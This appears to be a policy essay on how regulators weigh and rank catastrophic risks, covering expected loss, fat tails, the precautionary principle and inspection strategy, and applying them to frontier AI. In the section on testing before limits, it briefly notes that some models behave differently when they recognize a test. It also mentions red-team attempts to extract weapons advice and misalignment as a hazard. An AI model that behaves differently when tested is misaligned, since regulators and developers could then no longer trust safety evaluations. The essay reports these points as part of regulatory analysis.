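Expected loss works best when extreme events are rare enough to have little effect on the average. Adult heights fit this description because no adult is ten times as tall as another, but losses from disasters often don't. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled about 257,000 barrels of oil in 1989, and the Deepwater Horizon well spilled 4.9 million in 2010, nearly 20 times as much. Statisticians say such losses have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that these outliers account for a substantial share of the expected losses from catastrophes.

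A small change in the probability of the largest disasters can greatly change the total expected deaths. For example, a hazard might have a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and smaller chances of killing 10,000, 100,000 and so on up to a billion. The table shows the expected deaths from three of these seven death tolls and from all seven combined, depending on how quickly the probability falls with each tenfold increase in deaths.

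| Each tenfold larger event is | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 1 billion deaths | All seven sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times as rare | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10 times as rare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 times as rare | 1 | 8 | 64 | 127 |

In the last row, half the expected deaths come from an event with a probability of about 1 in 16 million a year. No agency could tell these rows apart by watching the 1,000-death events, because those events have the same probability in all three.

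The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument further in a 2009 paper on climate change, with what he called a "dismal theorem". Scientists have limited data on how badly the climate could respond. They have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from the same data, and uncertainty about the spread fattens the tail. Weitzman also assumed, as economists usually do, that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In one common version of this assumption, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90 percent of its consumption, 10,000 times as much after a loss of 99 percent, and a million times as much after a loss of 99.9 percent.

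Suppose these three losses have probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar gives 0.1, 1 and 10. The probability falls tenfold at each step while the value rises a hundredfold, so each further step adds ten times as much as the one before, and the sum has no limit. A society that followed this calculation literally would give up almost everything it has now to be slightly better off in the worst case. Weitzman did not recommend that. He thought that a finite answer required a cap on how bad the worst case could be, and that the answer would depend heavily on that cap, which nobody knew how to choose.

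William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite. Nordhaus thought the second condition implausible, since it implies that people would pay almost any amount to remove the smallest chance of ruin, and societies don't do this about asteroids. When he put extreme values into his own model, disaster occurred only if several things went wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the bad news arrived.

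Nordhaus's argument is the stronger one for setting priorities. If AI, pandemics and asteroids all have infinite expected losses, a regulator can't use the theorem to decide which to work on first. But his point about governments responding in time is less reassuring for a hazard that could develop within weeks. Weitzman's warning also holds without infinite losses, since the answers in the table above are all finite and still differ by a factor of more than 60.

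### How little a clean record proves

Companies often answer such worries by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statisticians use the "rule of three" to check how much this proves. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 - p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so if the event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability is roughly 3/n.

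After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 percent. After ten clean years it is about 26 percent a year (the shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30). A regulator would need about 30,000 clean years to show with the same confidence that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A nuclear regulator can shorten the wait by pooling records from hundreds of reactors, but only if the reactors are similar and don't all share the same undiscovered flaw.

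AI developers can run far more trials, but the same arithmetic limits what they learn. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get weapons advice from a model and all fail, the success rate could still be 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would answer about 3,000. The attempts are also not independent when testers copy one another's methods, and the count arguably restarts with each new model.

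The figure 3/n is only an upper bound, and the true probability may be far below it. A clean record is some evidence that the risk is low, especially against predictions of trouble by now. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because any society that survives to examine its record will find no extinction in it.

### The opposite mistake

People can also give an unlikely catastrophe far too much weight. Sunstein named this error "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that title. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

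In one of the experiments he relied on, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people in 2001 how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock or a $20 fine.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment to avoid losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Median payment to avoid the shock | $7 | $10 |

A much larger probability led to a much larger payment when money was at stake, but made little difference when the threat was a shock. In a separate test, Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some were told the risk was 1 in a million and others 1 in 100,000. The tenfold larger risk raised the average payment less than threefold when the description was plain, and less than twofold when it called the cancer gruesome and painful.

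The evidence that people neglect probability is stronger than the evidence that emotion causes them to. The amounts people say they would pay to avoid small risks tend to be erratic even when the subject is dull, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that the shock result had more to do with the difference between money and other outcomes than with the difference between calm and fear. Whatever the cause, an agency that set its priorities by public alarm would be using a signal that hardly responds to probability.

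Putting the greatest potential catastrophe first, regardless of its likelihood, makes the same neglect official policy. Suppose hazard X could kill two million people and has a 1-in-10-million chance of doing so this year, while hazard Y could kill one million and has a 1-in-100 chance. Under this rule, staff would work on X, where the expected toll is 0.2 deaths, before Y, where it is 10,000. Even if they made X a hundred times less likely, they would have no reason to move on to Y, because X could still kill two million people and would stay at the top of the list.

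Defenders of the rule point out that estimates of likelihood for a new technology are often poor. But in this case, an agency whose estimates might be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction could still put Y ahead of X. That ranking would hold even if the agency had overestimated Y's likelihood and underestimated X's by nearly that much. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". That may be a defensible reason to forbid an activity, but it is a much weaker basis for allocating inspectors among activities that the law allows.

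### Making companies pay for the tail

A regulator might have less trouble with probabilities if the companies that create a risk had to bear its cost. Ordinary liability law does a poor job of making them pay for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm worth $5 billion causes $100 billion of harm, $95 billion falls on other people, and the firm had no financial reason to prevent that part. Legal caps can reduce what a company pays even further. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser wrote, US law capped an oil company's liability for a spill at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent.

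They propose two tiers. In the first, a single company, such as the operator of an oil well, would be strictly liable for all the harm from an activity, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The company would have to show in advance that it could pay for most possible accidents. They suggest initially setting that amount at the worst harm so far, which for deepwater drilling meant the $20 billion that BP set aside after its 2010 spill. In the second tier, the company would pay a yearly tax equal to the expected harm beyond its proven funds.

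The government might not know how large that tax should be, so other oil companies or insurers would bid to take on a small share of the excess loss. For example, a company might have $20 billion in proven funds and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which makes its expected excess loss $80 million a year. If the lowest bid to cover 5 percent of it is $4 million, the company pays the bidder that amount and pays the government $76 million for the other 95 percent. Halving the risk would save the company about $40 million a year, which gives it a reason to look for improvements that no inspector knows about.

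Viscusi and Zeckhauser would keep safety inspections, but regulators would mainly set the financial requirements and the tax. They argue that government engineers are paid too little to match the expertise of the companies they oversee, and that they learn about hazards later than those companies do. An agency that adopted the scheme could leave more of the moderate losses to liability and keep its inspectors for losses that no company could pay.

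The scheme is weakest for those same losses. Five percent of $80 billion is $4 billion, which a large insurer might be able to pay. Five percent of $10 trillion is $500 billion, and a bidder that expected to go bankrupt before paying that much would bid too little, just as the original company took too little care. Money also cannot compensate the dead, and no court would exist after extinction to hear a claim. The two economists recommend their system where one identifiable party controls the risk. That roughly describes a developer that runs a model on its own servers, but not one that publishes a model for anyone to download and alter.

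### Acting on a guess about AI

Any tax, limit line or expected loss for an AI catastrophe needs a probability, and no one can calculate it from past frequencies because no AI system has killed a million people. Developers replace their models within months, so even a long record for one would reveal little about the next, and attackers change their methods when safeguards improve. The figures come from judgment, like the 2026 expert estimates discussed earlier, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Individual researchers' estimates range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

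Averaging such estimates doesn't settle much. If four advisers put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 360, and nine-tenths of it comes from the first adviser. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 1 in 3,200. This treats the four more evenly, but a very low estimate then lowers the average as much as a very high one raises it. A regulator that means to use expected loss should use the ordinary average. It should therefore put most of its effort into checking whether the highest estimate is credible, because refining the lowest would barely change the result.

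The agency can also work backwards from a decision to the probability that would justify it. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, and the agency values each prevented death at $10 million, for a total loss of $10 trillion. A measure is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert. The costs and effects here are invented.

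| Measure | Cost a year | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the yearly chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting line | $500,000 | 1% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Inspections of developers | $50 million | 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ban on new frontier models | $100 billion | 90% | 1 in 90 |

The reporting line is worthwhile on all four advisers' estimates and the ban on none, so the agency can decide on both without knowing whose estimate is right. Only the decision on inspections depends on the disagreement, and three of the four advisers would approve them. All the thresholds would be lower if the agency counted future generations. They also depend on the share of the risk removed, which is a guess.

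An agency with a fixed budget has a stricter test, because its inspectors could be working on other hazards. If the same $50 million would prevent 20 deaths a year from ordinary hazards, the AI inspections should come first only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. Two advisers would then put them first and two would not, so the agency does have to judge between the estimates or get better ones.

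Nuclear engineers improve their estimates of unlikely accidents by dividing an accident into steps and testing each separately, since pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured. A regulator could do something similar for an attack with a biological weapon. Someone has to attempt it, a model has to be able to give useful help, the developer's safeguards have to fail, and the attack has to work. If each of these four probabilities is uncertain by a factor of 10, their product is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Inspectors can test the model's abilities and its safeguards directly. If those tests settled two of the probabilities, the remaining uncertainty would be a factor of 100, and the inspections would also have caught some bad safeguards.

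## When should a regulator act before the evidence is in?

Tests and inspections can narrow an uncertain estimate, but they take time, and a regulator has to decide what companies may do in the meantime. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before scientists have settled how real it is. Much of the principle's appeal comes from cases like asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that in these cases, proof of the harm often came too late to prevent it.

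### From "no excuse" to "not yet"

The mildest version of the precautionary principle appears in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed not to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists were not fully certain. They could still decide not to act for other reasons, such as cost.

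A stronger version moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes a risky activity, such as a developer. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists backed it in 1998 at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin. The strictest version prohibits an activity until people understand its dangers. The UN General Assembly came close to this in 1982, when it declared that activities "should not proceed" if nobody fully understands their possible harm to nature.

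Suppose one of three laboratory studies finds that a new weedkiller harms fish. Under the Rio version, officials cannot use the lack of a fourth study as a reason to delay restricting it. If the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, it has to pay for that study and show that the product meets a set standard. Under the strictest version, nobody may spray the weedkiller until scientists know what it does to fish.

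Defenders of the burden-of-proof version usually want a company to provide evidence that its product is safe, up to a threshold that the regulator sets. European law already requires this for medicines, pesticides and food additives before they go on sale. Critics sometimes take this version to require proof beyond any doubt that a product is harmless, which would stop all innovation.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it, but may prefer not to if the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise. This fits Driesen's account of how industry resisted EPA's requests for data under the US law on toxic chemicals.

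### The European Commission's conditions

The EU treaty bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. In the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials set six conditions for precautionary measures:

- Proportionality: the measure fits the level of protection that the EU has chosen, and does not aim at zero risk.
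- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment.
- Consistency: the measure resembles those already in force for similar hazards that scientists understand better.
- Costs and benefits: officials compare acting with not acting, over both the short and the long term, and give health more weight than money.
- Review: officials reconsider the measure as the science develops.
- Evidence: the measure can make somebody, often the producer, responsible for supplying the missing data.

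Officials should begin with a scientific evaluation and take account of a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible. They may then fund research, warn the public or do nothing. But the Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. The EU banned exports of British beef in 1996 because of BSE, or "mad cow disease", and the European Court of Justice upheld the ban two years later. It held that the EU did not have to wait until the danger was fully apparent.

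The review condition depends on what scientists have learned, not on how much time has passed. Letting a two-year restriction lapse on schedule while the studies were unfinished would defeat the purpose. The Commission also thought a tight budget should not excuse long delays in getting results.

These conditions help a regulator more with hazards already on its agenda than with choosing which hazards to put there. This is because every measure has to be proportional to the chosen level of protection, and the Commission left that choice to politicians.

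### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein (2003) objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a new heart drug might kill 100 patients a year through side effects and might save 1,000. A rule against creating any risk of death forbids both approving the drug, since 100 patients might die from it, and refusing it, since 1,000 might die without it.

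Sunstein argued that people think the precautionary principle gives guidance because they consider only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a drug's side effects trouble them more than the cures patients never get. They also tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. Sunstein still accepted that governments should spend money to guard against unlikely disasters, as they do to prevent terrorism.

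Critics make the opposite complaint about the Rio version, that it is trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But defenders of leaded petrol, for example, demanded something close to it in 1925, and a rule against that argument would have mattered.

Defenders of the precautionary principle usually reply to the charge of paralysis that only serious threats should trigger precaution, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This answers the charge in many cases, but not for the heart drug, where both risks are serious. For such cases, defenders have tried to specify when regulators should base the decision on the worst possible outcome.

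### When should the worst case decide?

One candidate rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Expected value instead weights every outcome by its probability. In an invented example, a regulator can either allow a product that has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous or keep it off the market.

| | If harmless | If dangerous | Worst outcome | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
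| Allow it | $1 billion | -$9 billion | -$9 billion | $900 million |
| Keep it off the market | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Maximin keeps the product off the market, while expected value allows it whenever the chance of danger is below 10 percent. At 10 percent, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $900 million. Maximin would still keep the product off the market if the chance of danger were one in a million, and society would give up an expected gain of almost $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $9,000.

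Few people would accept that as a general rule. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
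- The threats are realistic.

The product in the table fails at least two of these, because the regulator knows the probability and people would miss the $1 billion gain. If the product were instead a new food colouring that shoppers barely cared about, and credible but unquantified evidence suggested it could kill a million people, the regulator could easily defend keeping it off the market.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks a case where a precaution costs almost nothing and prevents a catastrophe is too easy. Many decision rules support taking that precaution, so the case gives no guidance on what to do when precaution is expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures the central cases.

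People who want to be careful can also disagree about which option is careful. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that officials could treat with iron acetate. The treatment would harm animals that drink from the lake (a loss of 5), but the lake's death would be worse (a loss of 12). Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen.

| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
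|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | -5 | -5 | -17 |
| Do nothing | -12 | 0 | -12 |

Under maximin, officials would do nothing, since the worst outcome is then -12 instead of -17. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they would choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is how much worse its outcome could be than that of the best choice. The maximum regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so they would treat it. Each rule has defenders who call it precautionary.

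An agency can also lean toward caution without basing its decision on the worst case alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the precautionary principle on the idea that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known. A simple way to apply this is to count the $9 billion loss twice. The regulator would then keep the product off the market if the chance of danger were above about 5 percent, rather than 10 percent. It would have to defend doubling the loss, but everyone could see that it had done so.

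### Two narrower rules

Steel treats every precautionary rule as having three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence has to be, how bad the harm has to be, and what precaution follows. The parts have to be proportional to one another, which Steel divides into two tests. The first, consistency, is that a rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. The second, efficiency, is that the regulator should choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first test.

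A rule that bans anything that might conceivably kill people fails the consistency test. It would ban a new vaccine, because the vaccine might have fatal side effects, but it would also prohibit that ban, because the ban would leave people exposed to the disease. A better rule might restrict anything that, according to scientific evidence, could kill a thousand people. If the disease kills thousands and the vaccine trials found no deaths, this rule would prohibit a ban on the vaccine but allow monitoring of the people who receive it.

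In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed his own replacement, an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should try to eliminate the worst case in the cheapest way they can find, and check that their measures don't create comparable dangers elsewhere. He later added that where harm is irreversible, it is worth paying something to keep options open, as an investor might pay for the right to decide later.

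Steel's and Sunstein's proposals are closer than their dispute suggests, because both require the regulator to examine the dangers of the precaution itself. The remaining difficulty is deciding when the evidence is too poor to support probabilities. Experts do estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they disagree so widely that a regulator could reasonably either use their estimates or treat the probability as unknown.

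### Six Greek myths

In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn offered a way to decide which hazards need precaution. Besides probability and damage, they considered how uncertain both are, how far the harm spreads, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how long it takes to appear, whether it falls unfairly on some people, and how strongly the public reacts. They then sorted hazards into six classes with names from Greek myth.

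| Class | Defining features | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very large damage, low probability, both fairly well known | Nuclear power accident | Risk-based limits |
| Cyclops | Large damage, uncertain probability | Earthquake | Risk-based limits |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Runaway global warming | Precaution |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, long-lasting and irreversible, with uncertain effects | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution |
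| Cassandra | Large damage and high probability, but a long delay | Gradual climate change | Public deliberation |
| Medusa | Small damage and low probability, but strong public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Public deliberation |

The myths are a memory aid. Damocles sat at a banquet under a sword that hung by a single hair. The Cyclops had one eye, and people facing a Cyclops hazard see only one side of it, how bad it could be. Pythia was the oracle at Delphi, whose prophecies were hard to interpret. Pandora opened a box and released evils that nobody could put back, and Cassandra gave accurate warnings that nobody believed.

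The response to each type of hazard depends on what is missing. For a Damocles hazard, engineers know roughly what could happen, so a regulator can set limits and require companies to make accidents less severe. For a Cyclops hazard, the regulator also needs to find out how likely an accident is. Too little is known about Pythia and Pandora hazards to base limits on calculated risk, so the regulator contains the hazard, looks for substitutes and pays for research. More research would help less with a Cassandra hazard, because the science is already good and people lack the will to act on it. A Medusa hazard calls for discussion, because an official statement that the risk is tiny rarely reassures people who distrust officials.

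Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, extended the approach to hazards whose effects spread from one field into others. One obvious weakness is that companies have an incentive to describe their own hazard as a Medusa, as the makers of leaded petrol surely would have done in 1925. A hazard can also change class as people learn more about it. Asbestos was something like a Pythia in 1906, and by the 1960s it was a Cassandra. The classes are therefore better as a record of what a regulator knows today than as permanent labels.

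### One technology in six classes

Frontier AI does not fit in one class, because its hazards differ on nearly all these criteria. The placements below are judgments, and some are debatable.

| AI hazard | Nearest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in AI that helps run a power grid | Damocles | Engineers can estimate failure rates and the size of a blackout |
| Help with a biological weapon | Cyclops | Past pandemics suggest the scale, but nobody knows how likely an attack is |
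| Misalignment | Pythia | Experts disagree about both the probability and the damage |
| Publishing a dangerous model for download | Pandora's box | Copies spread, and the developer can't recall them |
| Lost jobs and growing inequality | Cassandra | Many experts expect serious harm, but it builds up over years |
| Water used to answer a chatbot question | Medusa | Google's 2025 estimate for a typical text request was about five drops |

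The last row covers only the individual question. A large data centre in a dry region can be a real problem for its neighbours.

A single model could be in three or four of these rows at once, so "Should we take a precautionary approach to AI?" is a poor question for a regulator. Precaution fits misalignment and the publication of dangerous models much better than it fits grid failures, which ordinary safety engineering can deal with, or unemployment, which needs a political decision about who should bear the cost.

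### The argument over AI

Most of the recent debate is about hazards in the Pythia and Pandora classes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could, in theory, require precautionary regulation because scientists have not settled whether AI threatens human survival. It also criticizes opponents for using this uncertainty to ignore calls for urgent action, an excuse that governments agreed to give up at Rio.

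Others want the strictest form of precaution, a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

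The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against drastic restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and warn that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be more ordinary. For example, keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. They would put more effort into making society resilient. Models have become far more capable since the essay appeared, which makes its prediction of gradual change harder to rely on, but concentrated power is still a danger.

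Steel's consistency test shows where the disagreement lies. A rule against anything that could kill thousands of people might forbid frontier AI, but it might also forbid a ban, because a ban could delay medical discoveries that would save thousands. If the rule covers only human extinction, a ban passes unless it could make extinction more likely, perhaps by leaving development to less careful countries. The case for prohibition thus depends on treating extinction differently from other catastrophes and on whether a ban would hold. Gardiner's conditions don't clearly support prohibition either, because many people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI.

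The two sides are much closer on duties to produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead to endless delay. They want the earliest rules to help identify and study the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

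*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds two practical reasons to begin with the most capable models. Society is likely to be least prepared for what they can do, and only a few companies build them. The government can therefore keep track of the work without a huge increase in staff, so even a small agency could take this precaution.

Current AI laws mostly contain the milder versions of precaution. The EU AI Act and California's 2025 law require developers of the most capable models to assess or disclose serious risks and report incidents, but neither requires a regulator's approval before release. The EU's July 2025 voluntary code of practice for these models cites the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The AI Act is stricter elsewhere. It bans a few practices outright and requires providers of high-risk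 systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show before sale that their systems meet the Act's standards.

### Why information duties come first

The product in the earlier table also shows why a regulator should usually enforce testing before it enforces limits. Suppose a test costs $50 million, catches four out of five dangerous products and never fails a harmless one. The regulator keeps the product off the market if it fails the test. This table gives the expected value of each policy for three estimates of the danger.

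| Chance that the product is dangerous | Allow without a test | Test, then decide | Keep off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $900 million | $922 million | $0 |
| 5% | $500 million | $810 million | $0 |
| 20% | -$1 billion | $390 million | $0 |

Testing gives the best result at any probability between about 0.7 and 34 percent. An optimist and a pessimist whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 40 could therefore agree to require the test, even though they would never agree on a ban. A regulator following strict maximin would still ban the product, even if the test were perfect, because the worst outcome of testing would then be losing the $50 million spent on the test, while a ban would lose nothing. This is another reason not to use maximin without conditions like Gardiner's.

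The policy analyst Alan Randall reached a similar conclusion from the theory of precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a regulator needs less evidence of danger to impose a remedy if the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. Testing and incident reporting are more likely to do this than a fixed cap on what a model may do.

A regulator also can't enforce a limit on weapons advice without knowing what advice a model gives. If the developer has never tested the model, or has kept the results to itself, the regulator has to test the model before it can prove a breach. So it would make sense to check first that every developer of a frontier model has run the required tests, then that the tests were good enough, and only then whether the model stays within the limits. Incident reports belong near the start too, because they reveal dangers that nobody thought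 to test for.

A regulator can adopt a cautious default while it waits for results. Toxicologists often take the dose that seemed safe in animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe dose for people, until better data justify a different figure. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. It had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule that out. If a regulator treated models as dangerous until they were tested, developers would have a reason to supply the data.

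A regulator should act before the evidence is in when a company is about to do something irreversible. A developer can add a safeguard after a bad test result if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download. The regulator may therefore need to limit publication until the tests are done. The tests also have to be good, since some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A clean result from a poor test could do more harm than no result if people take it as proof of safety.

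Calling for more study can become a way to avoid dealing with a hazard, as it did with leaded petrol. A regulator can guard against this by announcing, before the tests begin, which results would lead to which limits, and what will happen to a developer that doesn't submit its results.

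## How does the order of enforcement change what companies do?

Announcing what will happen to a developer that hides its test results only helps if developers believe the announcement. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than the punishment will cost them, allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008), in *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law*, apply this idea to safety rules. A company that cares only about money will comply if

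chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the penalty is $40 million. It will run the test if it thinks the chance of detection is above 25 percent. Legislators usually set the maximum penalty, but the agency changes the chance of detection every time it moves an inspector. By choosing which hazards to work on first, the agency also determines which breaches are worth the risk to companies.

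A cap on the penalty can make the order in which an agency enforces its rules irrelevant. Suppose an untested product has a 5 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm, the test would cost the company $50 million by delaying the launch, and the law caps the fine at $40 million. The test is worth running because the expected harm is $100 million, but the company saves $10 million by skipping it, even if it is certain to be caught. The threat of a lawsuit may not deter the company either if the harm is more than it can pay. The agency then needs a power that removes the gain from skipping the test, such as the power to keep the product off the market until the company has tested it.

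The formula also assumes that companies know the odds. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a study of crime control, points out that a threat has no effect on people who don't notice it. It also argues that swift and certain punishment deters people more than severe punishment that is slow and unlikely. Companies probably calculate more carefully than burglars, but a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may not worry much about a fine that would arrive in five.

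### Why an announced list lets some companies relax

Enforcement is credible when companies expect the regulator to act if they break the rules. Publishing an order of priority can make enforcement credible to companies at the top of the list but remove the threat for everyone else.

Suppose an agency can inspect 20 of 100 companies a year, and each company will comply if its chance of inspection is at least 15 percent. If the agency publishes the names of the 20 in advance, those 20 comply and the other 80 can break the rules without risk of inspection. If it picks the 20 at random and keeps the names secret, every company faces a 20 percent chance of inspection, so all 100 comply with the same number of inspections.

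Ranking hazards has a similar effect inside each company. If an agency announces that it will spend the next two years on weapons safeguards, a developer can move engineers to those safeguards from privacy or incident reporting. The agency will see the safeguards improve but may not see the decline elsewhere. It can keep its priorities public and still limit this shift if it publishes the odds of inspection for each duty and keeps them all above zero.

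### One inspector and two companies

A simple game shows how an inspector should set the odds of visiting each company. Each year, companies A and B decide whether to comply, and the inspector has time to visit only one of them. The fine for a breach is $10 million. Breaking the rules saves A $4 million a year and B $3 million, and each breach causes an expected $20 million of harm to others.

A will comply if its chance of a visit is above 40 percent, since 40 percent of $10 million is $4 million. B will comply if its chance is above 30 percent. The inspector has 100 percent to divide between them, which is more than enough to deter both.

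| Inspector's plan | What A does | What B does | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit A | Complies | Breaches | $20 million |
| Visit A and B in alternate years | Breaches in B's years | Breaches in A's years | $20 million |
| Draw lots each year, 60% A and 40% B | Complies | Complies | $0 |

Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed odds a mixed strategy. Here, any chance of visiting A between 40 and 70 percent would work. Predictability costs $20 million a year. Taking turns looks fairer than always visiting A but is no better.

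Inspectors have to keep making random visits even when they find nothing. If the agency judges them by the number of breaches they uncover, they will be tempted to abandon random inspections that are working, and companies will eventually notice. The law can also limit random inspections. When Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from US paper mills in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, a Supreme Court ruling required EPA to choose which plants to inspect by neutral criteria such as location and the time since the last visit, which ruled out purely random inspections.

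An agency too weak to deter both companies does better to concentrate on one than to visit at random, even though the other then knows it won't be visited. Suppose the fine is only $5 million. Deterring A now takes an 80 percent chance of a visit and deterring B takes 60 percent, which adds up to more than the 100 percent the agency can divide between them. If it tosses a coin, each company faces a 50 percent chance, so both break the rules and the expected harm is $40 million. Always visiting A would halve that harm.

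### Concentrate on a few, then move on

Kleiman based a strategy on concentrating enforcement. He starts from a problem he calls "enforcement swamping." When more people break a rule, a fixed number of officers can punish a smaller share of them, so breaking it becomes less risky and more people do it.

In his example, 1,000 commuters can either pay $10 a day to park legally or park illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a 10 percent chance of a ticket, so parking illegally costs $3 on average and nobody has a reason to pay the $10. But if only 200 park illegally, the chance is 50 percent and the average cost is $15, so those 200 would start paying too. With the same drivers, fine and attendant, the result could be either that everyone parks illegally or that everyone pays.

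Chance events early on can decide whether companies mostly comply or mostly break the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) describes a teacher who could end up with a well-behaved class or an unruly one, with the same children, depending on what happens to go wrong at the start. A new regulator probably has a similar period in which companies are still finding out what they can get away with.

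To move the commuters from one pattern to the other, the attendant could announce that a quarter of the cars, chosen by number plate, will get tickets before any others. Those 250 drivers now face a 40 percent chance of a ticket, or an average of $12 a day in fines, so they start paying for parking. The attendant can then use almost all 100 tickets on the next quarter, while still ticketing anyone in the first who parks illegally again. After four rounds everyone pays, and the attendant writes hardly any tickets. O'Hare (2010), in *Rethinking How to Reduce Crime and Punishment*, compares the method to weeding a flower bed one square yard at a time.

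Whether a published list lets those at the bottom relax depends on what takes up the agency's time. A parking attendant can easily see every illegally parked car and spends effort only on writing tickets, so when the drivers at the top of the list comply, the attendant can move on to the next group. A safety inspector can spend a month at a company and find that it has complied, and that month can't be spent inspecting another. An agency should therefore announce an order for breaches that anyone can see, such as a missing report, and draw lots for those that only an inspection can reveal. According to O'Hare, Kleiman acknowledged that his approach can also go wrong with offences such as drug dealing, where both sides try to hide what happened.

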